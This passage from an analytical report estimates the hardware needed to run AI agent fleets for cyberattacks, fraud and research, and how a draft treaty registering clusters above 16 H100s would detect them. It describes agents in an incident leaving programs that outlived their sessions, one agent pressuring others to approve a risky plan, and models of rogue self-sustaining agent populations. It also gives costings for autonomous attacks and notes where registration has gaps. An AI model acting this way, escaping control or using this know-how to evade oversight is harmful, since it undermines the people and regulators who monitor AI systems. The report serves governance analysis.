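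METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of these milestones alone. It describes agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own runs so that others could use the results. Some left behind small programs that sent information to the board after the agents had finished. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the early work and for a time sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

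It is less clear how much the coordination helped overall. METR found duplicated work, agents that overwrote each other's files, and one agent that gave the others only 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. It also warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

Communication also uses computing power. By the evening of 9 July, a list of the board's top-level messages took up 14 MB. At four bytes per token, that is about 3.5 million tokens, thirteen times what fits in K2.6's context window (own calculation). Agents responded by setting up separate mailboxes. Without these or something similar, each new agent adds to what all the others have to read, and a larger group could get less done.

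The attack reached 700 agents without anyone planning it. A deliberate attack on a similar target could probably use fewer, but how many fewer is unknown because nobody has repeated the attack with a smaller group.

### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a more controlled test, in which the same attack can be repeated. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The network has around 20 machines in four sections, and the agent must reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

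AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

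The network is easier than most real ones. It has no defenders watching it, and the model pays no penalty for setting off alarms.

An attacker who fails can try again. If the attempts are independent,

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)*

The table shows how many attempts are needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, assuming each attempt uses its whole budget (own calculation).

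| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 300 million |
| 30% | 7 | 700 million |
| 10% | 22 | 2.2 billion |
| 1% | 230 | 23 billion |

The cost of these tokens depends on how many of them the model writes. At 35 tokens a second, writing 100 million would take over a month, so most of the budget is presumably text that the model reads, often repeatedly. If Moonshot AI charged its output price for K3 on every token, an attempt would cost $1,500 and seven would cost $10,500. Those are upper limits for K3, which may not be able to complete the attack.

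Shorter tasks can be very cheap. GPT-5.5 solved one particularly difficult reverse-engineering task in under eleven minutes for $1.73 in API charges, according to AISI findings quoted on Slashdot.

The hardware requirement is just as modest. If each request reads 128,000 tokens and writes 1,000, an attempt with a budget of 100 million tokens covers about 775 requests. One server with eight H200s, running a K2.6-like model, would process them in about two to three and a half hours, depending on how much of the text is cached. Ten attempts run in parallel would take between six hours and a day, and the 230 attempts in the last row would take between three and eighteen days (own calculation from the speeds given earlier, excluding time spent waiting for tools).

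A single server therefore has enough computing power for a great many attempts at an attack of this size. Against a real company, the defenders' response is more likely to limit the attacker than computing power is. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then fix the weakness or cut off the attacker, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. Someone attacking hundreds of companies at once would avoid this problem by trying each only a few times, but would need more hardware to do it quickly.

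### More attempts or a better model

Raising the success rate from 30 to 60 percent means three attempts do the work of seven, so the improvement in Mythos Preview would be equivalent to slightly more than doubling the computing power. Both rates are uncertain, however. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in another quarter (own calculation).

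AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment, provides firmer evidence of progress. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers and could not complete the network. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. When a model lacks an ability that a network requires, its attempts tend to fail in the same place, so the formula above is too optimistic and more chips would mostly produce more failed attempts.

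More computing power also helps strong models more than weak ones. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets, and expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart, in which the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early while those for the newest models climb steeply past a million tokens. An operator therefore can't make up for a weak model just by adding hardware.

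A strong model can do the same work with far fewer tokens. In a separate set of short tests, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for the network. Six of those tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours each. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time within the limit, and solved the sixth reliably once AISI removed the limit.

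The Hugging Face incident supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. About 95 percent of the agents ran the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale that presumably needs similar hardware. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to the research model. Part of the difference may be due to how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, but training probably mattered too.

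OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had larger reasoning budgets, so the behaviour depended on how long each agent could work as well as on how many there were. An operator with a fixed number of chips can let each agent work longer by running fewer of them.

AISI ran its attempts separately, so its results don't cover agents that share what they learn. The formula for repeated attempts would underestimate such agents' chance of success, because each could start from the others' progress. The incident suggests that sharing can be an advantage, and it remains the best argument that large fleets matter. For a network like AISI's, however, a better model seems to help more than additional chips, and it can be downloaded. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones on average, so the owner of a server may not have to wait long for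 a better one.

### Attackers who used somebody else's chips

An attacker who can use a hosted service doesn't need hardware of their own. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and used the coding agent Claude Code for 80 to 90 percent of the work.

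Intruders can also run models with stolen access. METR (2026) disclosed in August that an intruder took one of its access keys in March 2026 and, over three weeks, used up about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models.

Rules about who may own chips barely affect such cases, because the hardware belongs to a company that is allowed to have it. GTG-1002 was exposed because its requests went through Anthropic's service, where Anthropic could examine them and stop the campaign. If the group had run the model on a private server, nobody outside the group would have seen the requests.

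One server with eight H200s would have been large enough. It could run three or four long K2.6 sessions at once for each of the 30 targets, at roughly 10 tokens a second per session (own calculation). A state-sponsored group could surely have afforded one. The group may have used Claude because Claude was better than the open models of 2025, or because a hosted service was more convenient. If the reason was quality, the next such group is more likely to run its own model, because the gap between open and closed models is narrowing.

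## Estimates of AI populations in the thousands and millions

Harmful uses of AI differ greatly in how many sessions must run at once, and so in how much hardware they need beyond the chips that hold the weights. Giving one person expert advice takes a single session, so any machine that can run the model is big enough.

Fraud and persuasion take many short sessions. If the operator can write the messages in advance, as in Puri's Brexit case, the sessions don't have to overlap and a slow machine is enough. Live conversations are more demanding because people are waiting for replies. Suppose an operator keeps 10,000 conversations going, each with 8,000 tokens of history, and sends every person a 100-token reply once a minute. This takes about 17,000 tokens a second, less than the output of 700 agents running nonstop. Three chips of a GB200 rack could do the computing, but K2.6 and the saved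 conversations would fill the memory of 19 chips unless the software moved waiting conversations elsewhere (own calculation). A real campaign might look quite different.

The population size for automated AI research is harder to estimate, because the known examples range from nine agents to tens of thousands. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration, published in April 2026, in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem and shared their findings on a common forum. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap that defined the task, whereas two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, or about 90 each, and used roughly $18,000 of computing.

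That is $22.50 per agent-hour. Running an agent on a model like K2.6 should cost about 30 cents an hour at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour (own calculation, for a long and mostly cached context). The difference presumably paid for the experiments, a more expensive model, or both. AI research therefore probably needs more chips than the number of agents suggests.

At the large end, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic also screens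 every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Someone doing the same research on private hardware could omit this screening.

The table gives the number of chips needed for several population sizes (own calculation). It assumes a model like K2.6. Except in the second row, it also assumes that each agent generates 35 tokens a second with 128,000 tokens of context, 90 percent of it cached. Anthropic's models may well be larger, and the table leaves out chips for experiments.

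| Workload | Sessions | GB200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to one person | 1 | 4, to hold the weights | 9 kW |
| Live conversations | 10,000 | 19 | 41 kW |
| One research project | 9 | 4, to hold the weights | 9 kW |
| A company's research agents | 30,000 | 1,900 | 4.1 MW |
| A population of a million | 1,000,000 | 63,000 | 137 MW |

A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be limited by how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. So someone with 30,000 agents might get much less than a thousand times the research that 30 agents produce.

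### Populations that sustain themselves

The largest numbers come up in discussions of agents that no human controls and that add new agents faster than they lose old ones. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model such a population with simple mathematics borrowed from ecology. They count any active AI system that can help add others as one member. A coordinating agent and its sub-agents count as a single member if they act as one system, and a copied file of weights that nobody is running doesn't count.

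In each interval of time, the population tries to add members and also loses some, for instance because agents run out of computing budget or somebody shuts them down:

*change per interval = N × (κ × p − μ)*

Here *N* is the number of members, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new members per existing member after a success, and μ is the fraction lost. The population grows if *p* is larger than μ/κ and shrinks if *p* is smaller.

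If the agents work alone, *p* depends only on how capable each one is. A thousand agents then have a thousand times the additions and losses of one agent, so the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows. If they work together, *p* can rise with *N*. A small population may then die out while a larger one made of identical agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

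To say how *p* rises with *N*, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that searching one level deeper always resolves the same share of the cases that would otherwise fail, while each further level multiplies the work. Success therefore improves slowly as work increases. They also assume that the useful work of a group grows as a power of its size. Together these assumptions give

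*chance of failure for N agents = chance of failure for one agent × N^(−s)*

where *s* combines how hard the search is with how well the agents cooperate (own simplification, taking a single agent as the reference point).

The critical size is extremely sensitive to *s*. Suppose a lone agent succeeds 10 percent of the time and the population needs a 30 percent success rate to replace its losses. These numbers are invented to illustrate the sensitivity (own calculation, with chips counted as in the previous table).

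| Value of *s* | Fall in the failure rate from ten times as many agents | Critical population | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 12 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 150 | 10 |
| 0.025 | 6% | 23,000 | 1,450 |

The values in the middle column look close enough that an experiment would struggle to tell them apart, yet they move the threshold from a dozen agents to a number that would need a fair-sized data centre. Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy model that isn't meant to make precise predictions. They recommend that developers enlarge agent populations gradually in controlled settings, measure how cyber ability grows with population size, and repeat the measurement for every new generation of models. A test of a few agents can't establish that a large group is safe. This seems true even if the equation is wrong, provided that groups can do things their members can't.

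There is some evidence that large groups of AI agents can work together effectively, but not much. Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment in which coordinated teams beat a single agent at exploiting software flaws. They also draw on the Hugging Face incident, though it is unclear how much coordination helped there. Their largest example is OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that a company can run a group of that size, but not that the group could keep itself running.

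Two of the model's assumptions make unlimited growth too easy. It holds κ constant, so computing power never becomes scarce, and it holds μ constant, so a large population is no more likely to attract attention than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that later versions could let both vary. A million agents would need about 63,000 GB200 chips, which would belong to somebody, and would use as much electricity as a large data centre. If losses rise steeply enough with size, a population could pass the lower threshold, grow for a while and then stop, or it could never grow.

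### Epoch AI's digital workers

An AI population counted in agents is hard to compare with a workforce, because one agent may do more or less in a day than one person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) tries to convert chips directly into human-equivalent workers. It estimates about 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the number that match a day of human work. It estimated each number in two ways.

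Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's models generated each day. The first started from the chips OpenAI was using to run models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. At 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, these perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate started from usage. It multiplied 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for other customers, which gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

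To convert OpenAI's token output into a number of human workers, Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. That is about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that METR had timed with human experts. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. By this measure, OpenAI's output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. The final estimate combines the two approaches.

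Seven million workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 workers per chip. The table applies this ratio to smaller fleets (own calculation, dividing both ends of Epoch AI's interval by 480,000).

| H100-equivalents | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 1,500 | 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 830 | 15,000 | 630,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 150,000 | 6.3 million |

The central estimate implies about 460 tokens a second per chip. DeepSeek's fleet averaged more than twice that with a model that was probably smaller, so the throughput looks reasonable. The conversion from tokens to people is much less certain. An agent that writes nonstop at 35 tokens a second is equivalent to 0.4 to 4 workers when compared on software tasks, and to 13 when compared on speed of thought (own calculation).

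Other ways of converting computing power into workers give different estimates. *Compute as People*, an essay by the commentator caseymilkweed, uses prices and a set of AI research tasks to estimate that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert labour. At that rate, a chip running all day would replace about six people working eight hours each (own calculation). The older approach, which *Counting AGIs* also takes, divides the available computing power by what one human-level system would need. Epoch AI uses the human brain's estimated computing power as the divisor and gets only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI's whole fleet, or one for every five chips. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though the two headline figures differ by a factor of about 70.

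All the estimates based on tokens or prices count only work that the models can already do. Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million employees, because people can do many things that current models can't do with any amount of computing. The 1,500 workers in the table's first row therefore represent a very large supply of the work the model is good at, not 1,500 competent criminals or scientists. An operation that also needed other kinds of work would still have to find people to do it.

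More recent work by Epoch AI counts agents instead of workers. In October 2026, it estimated that the accelerator memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. A rogue or criminal population of a million frontier-model agents would take up roughly 0.6 to 3 percent of that capacity (own calculation), and a population of a few thousand would take up a negligible share.

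### When chips matter more than weights

These counts are based on a fixed amount of computing per agent. But an operator can often get better results from the same model by using more computing to let it reason for longer or make more attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers the case where most future progress comes from this extra computing while the underlying models improve slowly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times as much computing to reach the new level of performance, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

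A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it but must still pay to run it, so the theft is worth less if running the model becomes the main expense. Published weights are also worth less if the model needs a lot of computing to perform well. In both cases, having chips would matter more relative to having the weights. An earlier version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), claims outright that such a shift would reduce the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones. By October, Ord had added "somewhat" to both claims.

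The argument works well for the lower rows of the workload table. A hundredfold increase would turn the 1,900 chips for 30,000 research agents into 190,000, which would draw about 410 MW. Few organisations could assemble that much hardware, and none could do it secretly. Even 700 agents would need 4,400 chips instead of 44 (own calculation).

It works badly at the top of the table, as Ord points out. Someone who needs excellent performance on a few tasks doesn't have to pay for scale, and inference scaling lets more models reach the level they need. The hardware figures support this. A server with eight H200s can hold about 118 long K2.6 sessions, so it can make a hundred attempts at one problem in parallel. Ord mentions increases of up to 100,000 times for a few important tasks. If each attempt took an hour, the same server would finish 100,000 in about 35 days (own calculation, ignoring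 that sessions slow down when the memory is full).

Repeated attempts help only when a person or program can pick out the good ones. Ord notes that extra inference is most useful where solutions can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and that performance often stops improving however much computing is added. More chips hardly help when a model has to reason in one long chain. A hundred times as much reasoning turns an hour into about four days, whether the operator is large or small.

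Evidence from the past year is mixed on Ord's premise. AISI's results with large token budgets fit it, but GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 don't, because they came from new weights rather than more computing.

A shift from training to inference would also make many of the relevant chips harder to monitor. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but an operator can split inference among many sites. Ord therefore expects customer checks, monitoring of data centres and export controls to become less effective, even though chips would matter more.

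### The falling cost of a fixed ability

However, the computing needed for a given result keeps shrinking. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given score had fallen by a factor of about five to ten per year for frontier models, in areas that included mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is higher, with the cost of a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill falling by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 per year.

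Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI focused on this in a reply to Ord in February 2026. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), he accepted that newer training methods make models use more inference but thought that Ord greatly underestimated how fast inference gets cheaper. If costs fall fivefold each year, they offset a hundredfold increase in inference in just under three years; if they fall 13-fold each year, this takes less than two years (own calculation).

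However, falling prices are an imperfect guide to how many chips an operator needs. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition cuts sellers' margins, and neither lets an operator do the same work on fewer machines of the same kind. If better models and software accounted for only a threefold gain each year, cancelling the hundredfold increase would take a little over four years (own calculation). Memory also limits how few chips an operator can use. K2.6 needs four GB200 chips to hold it, so an operator who wants to use fewer has to switch to a smaller model.

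Much of the saving comes from switching to newer models, which often reach an old score with less computing. This partly undercuts Ord's conclusion about weights. Someone with a stolen model from 2025 can improve the software around it, but to benefit fully from falling costs they need newer weights, which the developers of open models regularly release for free.

The efficiency gains also apply to a fixed level of performance, and some harmful tasks require a rising one. Advice on a problem whose difficulty doesn't change takes less hardware every year, until hardware is hardly a constraint. But a fraudster has to keep up with victims' improving filters, and an attacker has to keep up with targets that use the latest models to find and repair their own flaws. Anyone who wants to compete with Anthropic's 30,000 research agents has to keep up with them too. The number of chips these operators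 need may not fall at all, because they will use each efficiency gain to run a stronger model or make more attempts.

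## A draft treaty that would register clusters above 16 H100s

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has written what is probably the strictest detailed proposal for tracking AI chips. Its researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more powerful general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

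The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations and requires inspectors' approval for runs above 10^22. People could keep running existing models. To enforce the training limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are, so governments would have to declare every cluster above 16 H100s.

Testing such a rule on people who only run models is slightly unfair, but still useful because the threshold is so low. A fleet too small to fall under this treaty would probably escape any looser rule as well.

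### What counts as a covered cluster

The treaty covers any set of chips with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same job over a network. Scher and colleagues give as examples a single GB200 rack, three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, Huawei's CloudMatrix384 and every supercomputer.

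The first version of the draft limited only computing capacity. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the team added the memory limit in April 2026 to make it harder to train a large model on many small, scattered machines.

Each government would have 120 days to find the covered clusters in its territory, bring them into declared facilities and register their location, chips and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move the chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do.

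The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is far below earlier ones. Sastry and colleagues describe a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that asked for reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, or more than 6,000 times the treaty's threshold (own calculation).

### Why 16

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-H100 threshold mainly by calculating how long a forbidden training run would take. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone just below the limit could therefore do a small training run without telling anybody, but a run large enough to break the ban would be impractically slow.

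The threshold is also meant to exclude hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many, and nobody would accidentally exceed the threshold with a few old games consoles.

A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, so even a limit of 16 is ambitious. They call their numbers best guesses and say the limit may have to drop to eight.

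The time argument doesn't apply to running a model. Two years is a long wait for a training run, but one server with eight H200s could complete an attempt at AISI's simulated network attack in a few hours.

### Which fleets would have to register

The table applies the two limits to hardware from the earlier cases. The figures are our own calculation, which counts an H200 or H800 as one H100-equivalent and a B200 or a chip in a GB200 rack as 2.5.

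| Hardware | What it could run | H100-equivalents | Accelerator memory | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server with one graphics card | K2.6, one or two long sessions | under 1 | 32 GB | no |
| 8 H200s | K2.6, about 118 long sessions | 8 | 1,128 GB | no |
| 16 H100s | one copy of DeepSeek's V3 | 16 | 1,280 GB | no, exactly at the limit |
| 8 B200s | K2.6, or adapter training for it | 20 | 1,490 GB | yes |
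| 16 H200s | Kimi K3 | 16 | 2,256 GB | yes, for memory alone |
| 48 H200s | 700 agents | 48 | 6,768 GB | yes |
| One GB200 rack | K2.6, about 1,150 long sessions | 180 | 13,400 GB | yes |
| 200 H100s | full fine-tuning of a trillion parameters | 200 | 16,000 GB | yes |
| DeepSeek's 2025 fleet | 93,000 short sessions | 1,814 | 145,000 GB | yes |
| 1,900 GB200 chips | 30,000 research agents | 4,750 | 353,000 GB | yes |

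The treaty would require registration of every large fleet, including the hardware for a group of agents the size of the one that attacked Hugging Face. The most important hardware it would leave unregistered is a server with eight H200s, which has half the computing capacity allowed without registration and about 150 GB less than the allowed memory. The server can hold a trillion-parameter model even at 8 bits, with room for about 28 long sessions (own calculation, using K2.6's cache size). With the model at 4 bits, it could give one person expert advice, run a small research project or keep several sessions going against each of 30 targets.

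Eight B200s do the same jobs faster and would have to register. The treaty would therefore cover the newer machine but not its counterpart from the previous generation, although either could do serious harm in the wrong hands.

The memory limit also affects inference in a way that MIRI doesn't discuss. Kimi K3 needs two H200 servers, which have exactly the permitted computing capacity, so the first version of the treaty would not have covered them. The revised version does because they have nearly twice the permitted memory. Of the six large open models compared earlier, K3 is the only one whose released weights don't fit below the memory limit.

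Whether a closed model could run on an unregistered cluster depends on its parameter count, which is disputed. Estimates for GPT-5.5 include 1.5 trillion and 9.7 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, the model would fit at the lower estimate but would need almost four times the permitted memory at the higher one (own calculation).

Another gap comes from counting only accelerator memory. A server that keeps a model's experts in ordinary memory has a terabyte or more of it, but the treaty would count only the 32 GB on the graphics card. It is less clear whether the treaty would count the memory in desktops whose processor and graphics share one pool. If it did, four of these desktops, which could hold K3, would exceed the memory limit with a combined computing capacity of about an eighth of one H100 (own calculation). MIRI's announcement refers to high-bandwidth memory, a faster kind than these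 desktops use, so the drafters probably didn't mean to include them.

Halving the limit to eight H100s would close part of the gap. If the memory limit also halved, to 640 GB, the server with eight H200s would have to register. Eight H100s would be exactly at the new limit and would not have to register, but they can barely hold K2.6. However, a 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 takes up only about 400 GB and would fit on four H200s with some room to spare (own calculation). Artificial Analysis rated GLM-5.3 level with K3, so an unregistered machine could still run one of the best open models.

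The treaty could make such a machine hard to buy, even if its owner never had to register it. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, even sales of little more than one H100-equivalent. The coalition would also track every newly made AI chip until it was installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, the tracking rule leaves no way for a private owner below the threshold to get a new server, although another article lets such owners keep their chips. The gap may therefore apply mostly to chips people already have.

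The number of loose chips is uncertain. Scher and colleagues don't expect many to remain once governments have registered the clusters. But they think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for 12,500 to 125,000 eight-chip servers (own calculation). Many of these chips are presumably in large data centres, where inspectors have a better chance of finding them.

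### Weights that are already public

Scher and colleagues admit that it "is not feasible to prevent people from using" open models, but conclude that a treaty could still prevent large modifications. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and had published the weights of many of them.

The fallback is a cap of 10^23 operations on further training of any model made before the treaty. Runs above 10^22 would need approval, as with new models. For K2.6, 10^22 operations is enough to train on about 52 billion tokens of text (own calculation), so an owner could fine-tune it on a very large dataset without reporting anything.

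The cap would probably prevent anyone from turning an old open model into a much stronger general one. It would do little to prevent smaller changes, which can still make a model more useful for a particular job. The published K3 run that raised a mathematics score from 13 problems to 23 used roughly 10^19 operations, a ten-thousandth of the cap (own calculation, excluding prompts).

The post-training cap is also harder to enforce than the ban on new training. If 16 H100s take two years to perform 10^24 operations, they take about 73 days to perform 10^23 (own calculation), so an unregistered cluster could exceed the cap within a few months. Memory would constrain the operator somewhat, because 16 H100s don't have enough for full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model. The operator would have to train an adapter or choose a smaller model.

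### Checking what a known cluster is running

Registration shows the coalition where a cluster is. The treaty also provides for monitoring what the cluster is doing, through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared jobs. The main purpose of this monitoring is to distinguish training from inference. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the coalition could allow inference and prevent most training by limiting the speed of those connections.

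A registered operator who used an open model to break into companies would still comply with that restriction. Rerunning some of the declared jobs might expose the operator, but only if someone looked at the content. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous.

The draft treaty put off the harder problem of controlling inference because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That reasoning is less convincing a year later, with about 30,000 agents working on Anthropic's research platform at any one time. The draft itself says that if a model can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments must control inference too, which would take more invasive measures.

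In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Lisa Thiergart had already considered what those measures could be. They explain that a verifier must know about every running copy of a model and then make sure each one has the required oversight.

The oversight could come from a classifier, a small model that checks the large model's inputs and outputs for prohibited content. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it could cost less than a tenth as much to run as the large model. It could be useful even if it missed most violations, because a serious violator would probably make many requests and inspectors would need to catch only one. If the classifier flagged just one in a hundred prohibited requests, an operator who made 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of being caught (own calculation, assuming the misses are independent).

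The main difficulty is knowing about every copy. Scher and Thiergart would prefer to lock the weights inside a few well-guarded data centres, but that is no longer possible once somebody has published or stolen them. The alternative is to put nearly all the chips that could run the model under one authority that can restrict how they are used. They think this may be feasible, though very difficult, if the model needs a lot of hardware, such as more than 64 cutting-edge chips, and likely infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware.

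Today's open models need far fewer than 64 chips. K2.6 normally runs on eight H200s and K3 on 16. Even a closed model of 10 trillion parameters, the top of the plausible range, would fit on 54 GB200 chips at 8 bits (own calculation, for the weights alone). The same model would need 71 H200s, which is above the 64-chip line, so newer chips are making the problem harder even when the models don't change.

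Scher and Thiergart point out that restrictions on data-centre chips could still be effective if consumer hardware runs a model much more slowly than those chips do. The earlier figures for K2.6 support this for large groups of agents. Matching the output of 700 agents would take nearly 400 pairs of desktops, even at the highest speed their memory allows (own calculation). A single pair would be enough for one user who has one difficult question and can wait for the answer.

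Their judgement also assumes an opponent with a state's resources. A criminal group would find it harder to obtain chips without leaving a record, so verification might work better against it than they suggest, but the group may also need fewer chips.

### What satellites and power meters could find

Sastry and colleagues say that large AI sites are detectable, and they apply this point to running models as well as training them because services such as search and translation have billions of users. Someone running a model privately does not have to serve that many users.

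Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and call this "likely too small of a footprint" for finding secret data centres. The next table shows their ratio of power to homes alongside Scher and colleagues' ratings of satellite and aerial surveillance. Scher and colleagues rate this surveillance as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and somewhat useful at 1,000, and do not list it as useful at 100 or fewer. The last column interpolates between those sizes (own calculation).

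| Hardware | Power | Equivalent in American homes | Help from satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 10 kW | 9 | none |
| One GB200 rack | 160 kW | 150 | little or none |
| A fleet the size of DeepSeek's in 2025 | 2.2 MW | 2,000 | some |
| 1,900 GB200 chips, for 30,000 agents | 4.1 MW | 3,800 | some |
| 63,000 GB200 chips, for a million agents | 137 MW | 125,000 | a lot |

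The figure for DeepSeek's fleet is higher than the 1.3 MW given earlier because it includes the rest of the data centre as well as the chips. Even so, a service with 93,000 simultaneous sessions would use less than half the power that Scher and Thiergart consider too little to stand out.

An AI cluster drawing a few megawatts is also hard to distinguish from ordinary computing by its power use. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity and that more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. A high electricity bill is therefore a reason to inspect a site, but it is not evidence that the site holds AI chips. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as useful only for clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents.

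These ratings are the drafters' judgements, not results from trial searches. Their concrete example is that public satellite images show the transmission lines that supply aluminium smelters and desalination plants. They compare these sites to data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips, which would use hundreds of megawatts. The example makes it plausible that satellites could find the hardware for several million agents, but it provides little evidence about whether they could find a building with a few racks.

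Efficiency gains will probably make the search harder. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the computing chips deliver per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in three years a cluster equal to 5,000 H100s would need about 1.5 MW instead of 6 MW (own calculation).

For this reason, both papers rely mainly on tracking chips. At the level of 16 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues expect the most useful methods within a country to be compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over chips, undercover operations and monitoring of the black market. They expect sales records, inspections and interviews to help too, but less reliably. Whistleblowers and sales records become more important when other countries are checking from outside.

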